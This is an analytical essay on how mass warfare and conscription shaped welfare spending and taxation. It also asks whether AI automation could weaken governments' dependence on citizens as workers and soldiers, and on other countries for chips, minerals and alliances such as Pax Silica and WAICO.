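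The elite can motivate soldiers with a share of the enemy's wealth or with public goods that they would lose under the enemy. The wealth has to be divided among all the soldiers, while everybody can use the same road. In simplified form, one unit of spending on pay adds 1/n to each soldier's gain from victory, where n is the number of soldiers. One unit spent on public goods adds b, whatever the size of the army, so public goods motivate better once n is larger than 1/b.

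Suppose $1 million spent on schools is worth $2 to the average soldier. The same money spent on pay would give $20 each to an army of 50,000 but only 50 cents each to an army of 2 million. The elite should switch from pay to schools when the army passes 500,000. In the full model, the elite also uses public goods itself and pays out the enemy's wealth only if it wins, but the reason for switching is the same.

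In Alesina, Reich and Riboni's model, an elite can make people hate the enemy instead of reforming. Teaching a common language and culture makes public goods more effective, while hostile propaganda replaces them. Elites choose propaganda and keep the money when they cannot raise much tax, or when the enemy's public services are too good for them to match. The second case is a problem for the audience argument, which expects an attractive rival to encourage reform.

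Alesina and colleagues assume that the elite keeps its promises and faces neither elections nor revolution. Without either threat, the elite can go back to keeping the money when the war ends. The model therefore predicts reversal only in states where people have no other way to constrain their rulers.

As evidence, Alesina and colleagues note that defence, courts and police took about 60 percent of European public spending in 1850–1870 but only about 30 percent in 1920–1938, as spending on transport, education and health grew. The timing fits their model, but industrialisation and the extension of the vote could explain the shift equally well. They also cite research showing that American areas that received more welfare money in the 1930s supported the war effort more strongly in the 1940s. This supports the model's assumption about soldiers, but not its claim about why elites spend the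 money.

### The Second World War and social spending

Obinger and Schmitt (2017), in *The impact of the Second World War on postwar social spending*, asked whether the countries hit hardest by the war later spent more on welfare. This is separate from their study of competition between the two blocs. They built an index of war intensity for 18 Western countries from measures such as how long each country fought, how many people it lost and whether fighting took place on its territory. They then compared the countries' annual social spending from 1950 to 1980, allowing for income, trade, the share of old people, the strength of left-wing parties in government and the age of the welfare state.

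One extra unit on the index, roughly the gap between Norway and Italy, was associated with social spending higher by 1.14 percentage points of GDP. That was a substantial difference, since spending averaged 8.5 percent of GDP in the early 1950s. The difference remained statistically significant until the late 1960s and had practically vanished by 1980, because the less damaged countries caught up, not because spending fell. This suggests that a severe war brought forward a welfare state that other countries reached without such a war.

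Much of the extra money went directly to people whom the war had harmed. According to the summary in Obinger and Schmitt (2018), *The legacy of World War II on social spending in the Western world*, countries that had fought spent between 10 and 35 percent of their social budgets on war victims in the first years of peace. This spending fell as widows and disabled veterans died and orphans grew up. *The Impact of War on Welfare State Development in Germany* similarly attributes most of the direct effect of war in Germany to special benefits for veterans and other victims, and describes the effect on the main insurance schemes as slower and less direct.

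This makes the result a poor test of the bargain with soldiers, because the index mostly measures suffering. A government may support a bombed-out family out of need, for votes or from gratitude, and the spending figures would look the same in each case. The United States helps to separate these motives because about 16 million Americans served but there was little fighting on American soil. Washington paid generously for veterans' education and housing, while general welfare programmes stayed small. If military service won rights for everyone, American civilians gained rather little from it.

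Some wartime reforms did reach everyone. In *War and the adoption of family allowances*, Obinger and Schmitt find that countries were more likely to introduce family allowances during the Second World War and especially just after it. In *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022) report a similar burst of unemployment benefit laws after the First World War. They link it to demobilisation, economic crisis and social unrest, so fear of revolt probably contributed as well.

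Taxes on the rich fit the bargain better. Poor young men were less willing to fight if factory owners were making fortunes at home, and the conscription of men led to demands for a "conscription of wealth". The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent to 77 percent during the First World War. In Japan the top inheritance tax rate reached 90 percent after the Second World War. Governments also had to pay war debts, but if they had only wanted revenue, they could have relied on sales taxes, which fall more heavily on the poor.

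### After the draft

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. France and Germany kept conscription until after the Cold War. The end of the American draft does not clearly show that the government needed fewer soldiers, because the unpopularity of the Vietnam War had much to do with the decision, and the armed forces still had about 2.2 million members the following year. Even so, a young American man's cooperation mattered less to the government in 1975 than in 1968.

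The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners had argued that men old enough to fight were old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but the voting age stayed at 18. Britain lowered its voting age in 1969, nine years after its last call-up, so the change can hardly have been a concession to conscripts.

Social programmes mostly survived too, and governments continued to add new ones. Congress created a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975, banned discrimination against disabled people in 1990 and extended health insurance to millions in 2010, but it also ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families in 1996. Governments could make such reforms without a mass army. Canada and Japan had no conscription after 1945, yet Japan extended health insurance and pensions to its whole population in 1961, and Canada legislated for national health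 insurance in 1966.

It is harder to tell whether reform slowed. During the 1980s social spending hardly changed as a share of output in Britain and the United States. It rose in France but was flat in West Germany, both of which still had conscripts. Ageing populations distort these totals, as they do those after 1989. Economic growth had slowed after 1973, which gave governments a reason to economise whatever the size of their armies.

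The clearest reversal has been in taxes on the rich. The top American income tax rate was back down to 25 percent by 1925, soon after the wartime army went home. After the Second World War it stayed at about 90 percent until the early 1960s, then fell to 70 percent by 1965 and 28 percent by 1988. Inheritance taxes have fallen further than income taxes, and Obinger and colleagues note that average top rates have only recently returned to their interwar level.

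The end of conscription does not explain these tax cuts well. The first large American cut came while the draft was still in force. Sweden still had conscription when it abolished its inheritance tax in 2004, and Austria, which let its inheritance tax lapse in 2008, still conscripts. The important factor may have been the memory of a war in which some people had died and others had profited, rather than conscription itself. From the 1970s, rich people also found it easier to move their money abroad, which gave governments another reason to tax them less.

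Voters could protect their pensions, as they did after 1989, but high taxes on the rich depended more on a general sense of fairness. This may be why those taxes fell while pensions mostly did not. A state that needs fewer soldiers can lose its reason to make new concessions and still be unable to withdraw old ones, at least while elections decide who governs.

The soldiers themselves did well. Congress roughly doubled recruits' basic pay in 1971 to attract volunteers, and in 2008 it passed a more generous scheme for veterans' education. ScienceNordic describes veterans' benefits in the United States and Israel as increasingly generous, with a growing gap between veterans and civilians, although Israel still has conscription. The American pattern roughly fits Alesina and colleagues' model, in which a state can motivate a small army by paying its soldiers without offering anything to the rest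 of the population.

All of these countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers when they ended the draft. Britain and the United States ended it while they still had a Soviet rival. France and Germany ended it after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so any later slowdown in reform there could be due to the end of the Cold War rather than the end of the draft. The survival of the welfare state after the draft is therefore good evidence that reforms can outlast the need for soldiers, but much weaker evidence about a state that needs neither soldiers nor workers.

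## Whether AI reduces the need for workers and soldiers

Governments still depended on workers and taxpayers after the draft ended. According to step 3 of the audience argument, AI would weaken that dependence and reduce the remaining need for soldiers. At home, this step concerns governments' need for their citizens. Exit matters less there because few citizens of today's AI powers would turn to the rival, and no Western party as large as Italy's post-war communists wants to copy the Chinese system. Most people are left with voice, which they can use through votes, strikes and refusals to obey.

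### What governments get from their people

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites share power because they fear the consequences of refusing, and this argument extends naturally to automation. In their later work, they argue that industrial elites accepted democracy more readily than landowners because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Refusing democracy also became more dangerous, because urban crowds, strikers and reluctant conscripts could badly damage an industrial state. If machines could do almost everything better and more cheaply than people, strikes and draft resistance would achieve little, and machines might suppress protests as well. The owners would also have more to lose from elections, since a population living on welfare payments would probably vote for heavy redistribution. On this argument, people's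 bargaining power collapses only when their labour has lost nearly all its value.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine look at where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average OECD country got 11.5 percent of its revenue from taxes on companies and most of the rest from taxes on people's pay and spending. Norway gets about 30 percent from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. Drago and Laine think the curse will have taken hold when other countries' budgets start to look like these, with AI profits in place of oil. By this test, a government could lose interest in its people while many of them still had jobs. But the test can mislead, since Ireland collects roughly a quarter of its tax from companies, mostly American multinationals, and still invests heavily in education.

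Kulveit and colleagues set no threshold and expect people to lose influence gradually. Their account includes police, soldiers and civil servants, and they point out that even tax collection depends on most citizens complying without force. People could lose some influence before AI replaces them, because firms and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. Generous payments to citizens would not necessarily restore the balance, because citizens would depend on the government for income instead of the government depending on them for taxes.

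von Knebel concentrates on conscripts and educated workers, and thinks that partial automation of either could already weaken democracy. AI might also help dictators with an old weakness, since the Soviet planners could never process enough information to run an economy well. On the other side, cheap autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state, and rulers might then still have reason to appease the public. von Knebel considers this possible but dangerous, because the same weapons would reach terrorists.

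All four arguments support the same general conclusion, but they place the decisive moment anywhere from the first automated tasks to the last, and nobody has tested when it comes.

### Tasks, pay and the power to stop work

The question is hard partly because three quantities can change independently: the share of tasks machines can do, the share of income that goes to workers, and the damage workers could do by stopping work.

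British coal miners made up only about 1 percent of the workforce in 1974, but most power stations burned coal. The miners' dispute with the government therefore put industry on a three-day week, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it. Ten years later the miners struck for a year and failed. The government had built up stocks of coal beforehand, and the power stations burned more oil. Miners were still doing much the same work, but the government could now do without them for long enough to outlast the strike.

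Pay can also mislead, as an invented example shows. An economy has 100 workers and 900 machines. Each unit of output takes one day's work, spread across a fixed range of tasks. Workers can do any task, but machines can do only some. Pay equals what one more worker would add to output.

| Tasks machines can do | Daily output | Pay per worker | Output lost if half the workers strike | Output lost if all strike |
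|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 10% |

When machines can do 80 percent of the job, workers do only the remaining fifth, so each of them supports five times as much output. Their pay rises because they are the bottleneck. At 95 percent, machines become the bottleneck. Fifty of the hundred workers are enough for the human tasks, and the other fifty do work that a machine could do and add no more than a machine would. Since any worker could replace any other, everyone's pay falls to what a machine would add, and workers' share of income drops from all of it to a tenth.

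The turning point in this example is 90 percent. With 9,900 machines it would be 99 percent, so wages fall later if machines multiply quickly. Real workers cannot switch jobs so freely, and owners always receive some of the income. But in a simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that workers will keep their power, and falling pay does not prove that they have lost it. At 95 percent, a strike by everyone would still halt production, but a strike by half the workforce would no longer do much harm. A strike would need almost every worker to join to succeed, which rarely happens.

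Labour's share of income has changed slowly. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Carles Boix's *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) cites estimates that it fell from about 64 percent after the Second World War to 58 percent from the mid-1980s onwards, and that labour's share fell by 5 percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. The fall was steepest in American industries that spend heavily on research, from 80 percent in the mid-1970s to 60 percent in 2011. These declines came before generative AI, so a further small decline would not show that AI was responsible.

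### Workers in late 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey of American adults in which 46 percent were using language models in their jobs by the summer of 2025. Adoption by firms is lower. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much work AI does, because a person who drafts one email with it counts as a user.

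The best evidence that AI has begun to reduce demand for labour comes from the employment of young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, and the result holds when technology firms or jobs that people can do from home are excluded. Employment fell mainly where firms use AI to automate work rather than to assist workers.

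The gap has since widened. Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* (2026) reports, from the August 2026 update of the research, that young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had changed at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Firms were mostly hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing staff. The update found no such gap among experienced workers, as newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα* notes, and no sign of widespread job losses. The researchers have not established how much of the gap AI caused.

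European evidence is mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports an autumn 2026 analysis by Germany's ifo Institute, which found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But total employment grew by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed. Longer education and a smaller generation of young people could explain some of the decline among young workers.

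Eurofound, an EU research agency, studied all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for people aged 15 to 29, a relative drop of 11 percent, and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent for those aged 30 to 49, a relative drop of 13 percent. Eurofound classified occupations by how much workers actually use AI, while ifo classified them by how much AI could in principle do, so the two may be measuring different things. Eurofound's age group is also much wider, which could hide a fall among the youngest graduates.

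Early measurements of output after firms adopted AI also vary. At one large software company, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time, and that adoption had no detectable effect on pay or hours. Both studies used systems from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than those of 2026, but they still show how a large gain on one task can become a small one over a whole job.

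### Soldiers and machines in Ukraine

Ukraine is short of soldiers and has adopted military robots faster than almost any other country. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that by February 2026 machines were increasingly holding its front line. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's count of ground-robot missions, which rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October. The robots spread because small attack drones had made it too dangerous to drive supplies to the front or fetch the wounded in ordinary vehicles. The count may be slightly inflated, because units earn points for each mission they log and can spend them on equipment.

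Most of Ukraine's robot missions are deliveries. Ukraine hopes to cut the number of soldiers in the most exposed areas by a factor of up to ten, but il Giornale's *Robot al posto dei soldati* cautions that its forces cannot yet replace infantry with robots. Even the ambitious forecast in ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026), based on a Forbes article, is that robots could take over up to a third of the infantry's functions at the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky has asked industry for at least 50,000 robots.

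Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive north of the town of Lyman, came closer to an attack by machines. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes how large drones dropped explosive ground robots ten kilometres behind Russian lines, while other drones and artillery struck command posts and river crossings. This made the attack less dangerous for the infantry, who still had to advance through the gaps and take the ground.

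Drones also require soldiers to work with them. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, calculated that about 250 of the 561 people in a British light infantry battalion, or 45 percent, would work with unmanned systems if the battalion matched Ukrainian practice. UA.News' *Britain Must Train Half of Its Infantry to Fight Using Drones*, which summarises the institute's findings, adds that drones work best alongside older weapons. For example, a soldier who lies down to escape mortar fragments is an easy target for a drone, but running from the drone exposes the soldier to the mortar.

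Governments have meanwhile been looking for more troops. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and in 2025 it began offering volunteers aged 18 to 24 about a million hryvnias (roughly $24,000) for a year's service. Germany passed a law in December 2025 that requires young men to answer a questionnaire about military service, as part of a plan to enlarge its armed forces. These decisions show that a country can build drones in huge numbers and still depend on people who may refuse to fight. They came before the rapid growth in robots in 2026, however, so they cannot show what governments will want in ten years.

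Cheap weapons may even strengthen ordinary people. In the same essay series, Drago and Laine retell an argument that bronze was so scarce in the ancient world that it could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. A small drone that costs a few hundred dollars looks more like iron, but an AI system able to command thousands of them looks more like bronze, because few organisations can afford the data centres it runs in.

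### How soon machines could replace most work

None of this is close to AI that replaces labour. Total employment has held up in the occupations most exposed to AI, armies still rely on people to hold ground, and governments still collect most of their money from people's pay and spending. There is evidence of a weaker job market for some beginners and a rapid change in how soldiers work, but not yet of a state that could do without workers or soldiers. The disagreement is over how long that will remain true.

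Some forecasts have AI replacing many workers within a few years. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that surpass the best programmers and then the best AI researchers during 2027. These systems improve their own successors and help develop general-purpose robots very quickly. If something like this happened, most people could lose their bargaining power within one or two election cycles.

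In the slow forecasts, AI takes decades to replace workers, which would give voters time to adapt their laws. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation only by 2116. These dates were much earlier than those given a year before, so they may change again. Boix thinks *quasi-automation*, in which AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, is more likely than full automation, but does not say when it might arrive.

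Drago and Laine take a middle position, expecting AI to improve steadily but robotics to slow the transformation of physical work. Office workers would then lose bargaining power well before electricians or infantrymen. Governments might depend on some workers for years after they stopped depending on others, and the two groups might not support each other.

### Rich democracies, voters and consumers

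Boix's main objection to the pessimists is that rich democracies have been very durable. Between 1800 and 2007 there were 69 cases in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with an income below $2,500 a head, in 1996 dollars, and none were in a country above $10,000. One reason may be that wealthy people mind taxes less as they grow richer. They can also move much of their wealth abroad if taxes rise too far. *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a short article by Boix from 2022, argued that incomes ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialisation should soften the political effects of automation.

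Every rich democracy in the record also needed most of its people to work, so the figures cannot show whether high income or dependence on workers protected democracy. The record also ends in 2007. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, has since classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018, when its income was well above Boix's line. Hungary continued to hold contested elections, so Boix would not have counted this as a collapse, but it suggests that democracy can weaken even in rich countries.

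Boix also argues that elections push politicians to respond to a shock as large as mass automation, because those who ignore it risk losing office. Boix calls this mechanism "re-equilibration", and it does not depend on income. Some pressure already exists. newmoney reports a Pew survey in which 73 percent of people under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 points in two years.

But the response could be less productive than in the past. In the twentieth century, companies employed the voters who wanted schools and clinics, so they gained from that spending too. AI firms that hire few people might resist it, and people without good jobs might ask for money instead. Wealthy donors could also weaken the influence of ordinary voters. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave between 10 and 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent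 in 2012. Boix considers political capture by wealthy AI owners a real threat. The objection therefore holds best in countries where elections still limit what the rich can buy.

People also matter as consumers. Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so companies cannot easily ignore ordinary consumers. But consumers get most of their money by working, and if wages collapsed, they could spend only their savings and whatever the government gave them. Drago and Laine think companies would then sell mainly to governments, wealthy individuals and one another. Such a collapse would take far more automation than anyone has seen, and consumers will probably keep some influence as long as most of them have jobs.

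### People who can block a data centre

AI also creates new forms of dependence. A data centre needs land, a permit and a lot of electricity, and the people who control these can delay it even if AI has every skill they have. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data-centre project after residents objected to its demands for water and power. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. Texas had mostly welcomed data centres before the pause there in August 2026.

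Like the miners, a few residents can hold up something important, but their power has narrow limits. The developer in Tucson kept pursuing its site even though it would not be part of the city, and a company that meets resistance in one county can usually try another. Governments can also override local objections in the name of national security. Residents have the most power before construction starts, because a finished data centre employs few people and no longer needs their permission.

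People who live near a site also have narrow demands. They usually want lower electricity bills, less noise or protection for their water, and a company can often satisfy them with a payment or a different cooling system. A national campaign could ask for more, such as a share of AI profits in exchange for permits. It would rely on voters and courts able to enforce the rules, so it would strengthen democratic pressure rather than replace it.

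### The staff of AI companies

AI companies depend on a few thousand specialists. OpenAI's employees were a contested audience at the level of a company in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days.

Employees have also influenced what AI companies do for the state. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff objected to Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That commitment depended on management's continued support, and Google dropped it in February 2025, almost seven years later.

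In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An open letter expresses employees' views but by itself does the companies little harm. Whether such a letter changes anything depends on whether managers believe the signers would resign or refuse to work, as managers believed of employees in November 2023.

Specialist AI staff are still a poor replacement for a mass audience. Like the soldiers of a small army, they are few enough to pay off, since $1 billion would give 1,000 researchers $1 million each. They may care about safety or military work, but there is no reason to expect them to bargain for other people's schools or pensions.

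Countries compete for AI researchers only in part. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic stays on the American side. Those who could plausibly work in China matter more, and von Knebel notes that Chinese firms have recruited many engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. Governments therefore have some reason to treat foreign-born researchers well, for instance over visas. This pressure is modest compared with what India and Ghana put on the United States over segregation.

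Automated AI research would weaken even this group. Von Knebel calls human talent a key bottleneck, but cites sources from 2020 and 2023 and adds that AI is already advancing in technical work such as chip design. The invented example suggests that the remaining researchers might be more valuable than ever while AI does 80 percent of the work. Once AI does almost all of it, their pay could fall and their threats to resign could lose force quite suddenly. In *AI 2027*, programmers and researchers are among the first workers AI surpasses, so the workers with the most leverage today could lose it before electricians do.

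Companies would probably keep some workers, because owners would want people to set goals, check results and control access to the most powerful systems. There would be fewer of them, and a company could choose them for loyalty. Even an easily replaced employee can tell a newspaper or a court what a company is doing, so a smaller staff would also mean fewer potential witnesses.

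## Whether AI powers still need other countries

An AI power that replaced its own workers with machines would still depend on other countries, because the machines would need chips, metals and electricity, and a lot of these come from abroad. Step 3 of the audience argument therefore needs a separate test for foreign audiences, starting with what the two AI powers get from other countries and how soon they could do without it.

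### What the AI powers take from abroad

AI powers' need for other countries is clearest in chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Washington will favour alliances that give it control of such bottlenecks.

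Both powers are trying to end this dependence, but progress is slow. TSMC took nearly four years to build its first Arizona plant and start volume production, and in 2025 the AI chips made there still went to Taiwan for final packaging. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of ASML's machine but had not yet made a working chip with it. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. AI could speed up the engineering, but someone would still have to build and test very large, delicate machines. At a guess, each country could make nearly all of its own advanced chips within ten to fifteen years, or much sooner if AI improves as fast as *AI 2027* describes. Until then, automation may increase the need for foreign suppliers, since an economy that runs on AI uses more chips.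 Those suppliers would be in a similar position to the workers in the previous section's invented economy, whose pay rose for as long as they were the bottleneck.

Minerals may matter for longer. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors and drones. IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* describes how China has used its hold over minerals in trade disputes with the United States. AI can help geologists find deposits and chemists find substitutes, but a new mine often takes more than a decade to open, and a country cannot mine ore it does not have. But the United States does not need any one supplier very badly, because Australia or Canada can sell much of what Kazakhstan can.

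American companies also look abroad for electricity and building sites, partly because residents at home object to data centres. These are probably the easiest foreign inputs to replace. A government willing to override local objections could build the data centres at home within a few years, and China already has ample electricity.

Foreign customers help pay for the next generation of models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, although use is a poor guide to revenue. AI could eventually make the home economy so large that foreign sales hardly matter, but that would require far faster growth than any rich country has had.

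AI cannot replace votes in international bodies, but an AI power may not lose much without them. A company whose models everyone uses can set a standard without a vote. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each had more than 120 co-sponsors, but neither was binding.

Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, argues that no country can supply everything AI requires, "not even the United States". Bean wants the American-led grouping to succeed, but the evidence supports him on this point. The countries an AI power needs most can rarely switch sides, however, which is a problem for the audience argument. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply the things that are hardest to replace, but they depend on the United States for their security. Most of the countries that could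 lean either way offer minerals, sites and votes, which Washington can often get elsewhere.

### The two groupings

Pax Silica is the State Department's grouping for securing the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists its seven founding signatories in December 2025 as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

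The terms are loose. In what appears to be the founding declaration, which the Government of Lithuania has published, the signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and stress the importance of cooperating to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that members get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, but that foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the consortia that will export them. Bean lists few tangible results so far. The 35 signatories of the statement, which Japan's Foreign Ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, expressed support for light regulation, joint research and private investment. They mentioned the rule of law as a shared value but made no commitments on it.

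A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration in San Francisco. In the declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed on definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called protecting them a shared endeavour, and planned working groups on matters such as supply chains and security.

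China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 28 other countries in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) adds Brazil, Egypt and Qatar. Qatar's membership is doubtful, because it also belongs to Pax Silica and later reports name Kazakhstan as the only country in both. Membership had reached 38 by August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

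Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters. Its stated aims are general, and what China offers alongside it appeals more to poorer members. President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places, new centres for applying AI with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

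The Chinese government has also given the organisation a doctrine. In a paper for a UN meeting in July, it called on countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. This promise reassures small states, but it also discourages members from asking what China does with AI at home, because that would count as China's own path. By contrast, American officials in the Cold War could not tell Indians that segregation was none of their business and still claim to lead the free world.

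Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks China and the United States talk differently because they need different things. In an Associated Press report of October 2026, carried by Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) and Business Standard, he says that Beijing has to court third countries to build an alternative coalition, whereas Washington already has a powerful network of allies. That gives influence to what he calls "swing countries", which both groupings court and which could join either. His explanation fits each side's tone, since China advertises openness and the United States advertises trust. But having allies does not remove the need for other partners. The United States had plenty of allies in 1950 and still worried about India, and in 2026 it has been recruiting India and Kazakhstan, neither of which is an ally.

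### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, large reserves of critical minerals and cheap electricity. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry too.

Kazakhstan needs American technology most. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and that the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. In June the government signed agreements with Firebird, an American developer, for a "Data Center Valley" in a coal-mining city. Madiyev says it will have 100,000 AI processors, with a planned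 investment of $10 billion, and he plans to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

China's contribution is harder to measure, but Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Madiyev described WAICO as a chance to help shape international AI rules. Kazakhstan has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and its Central Asian office. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

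Kazakhstan could manage without American cooperation more easily on models than on chips. Engineers built the two main Kazakh-language models on weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that the American company Meta had published. Anyone who has downloaded published weights can go on using them, so Washington could not easily take these models away. But it could refuse to license the next shipment of chips. Kazakhstan could buy Chinese chips instead, though they would be slower than American ones, at least for some years.

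Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" and that her country was in a "very precarious spot". Her remark shows how much other countries need the AI powers. Kazakhstan has something both powers want, but it would lose much more from a break with either one than that power would.

### Washington's warning

When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the grouping was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. By August 2026 it had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI statement. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes the draft as ruling out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and saying "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing".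 Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first. But in the October report the department said publicly that no country could be a trusted partner while substantively engaging in "initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

Washington has a security reason for this warning, since it fears that chips, designs and minerals will reach China through countries that work with both sides. Whatever the motive, the warning is an attempt to deter countries from dealing with China. As a barrier, it is much weaker than the Berlin Wall, because any government can still join WAICO if it is willing to lose its place in Pax Silica.

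The warning may deter small acts of disapproval most. A country in both groupings can switch orders between American and Chinese suppliers when they are almost equally good, and it might do so over a fairly minor grievance. A country that must choose would have to give up everything it gets from one side, which few governments would do over how another country treats its prisoners or minorities.

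Washington's insistence on a choice could also backfire, because some countries may choose China or try to build their own systems. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the American offer has to compete with Chinese technology and, in countries such as India, with home-grown systems. The threat will also have little effect if the State Department does not carry it out. When RUSI published its account on 22 October, Kazakhstan still belonged to both groupings. It did not sign the San Francisco declaration in November, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, including Germany and the Netherlands.

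### What swing countries ask for

The Associated Press report describes what several governments want from each side. The entry for India comes from Carnegie Endowment.

| Country | From the American side | From the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Chips, data centres, manufacturing jobs | Investment, a voice in AI rules |
| Indonesia | A part in American projects too | Membership of WAICO |
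| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia chips | An open model for a national AI platform |
| Singapore | Investment, such as Anthropic's new office | Possible membership of WAICO |
| Japan | Security, advanced chips, common standards | Cheaper models for low-risk uses |
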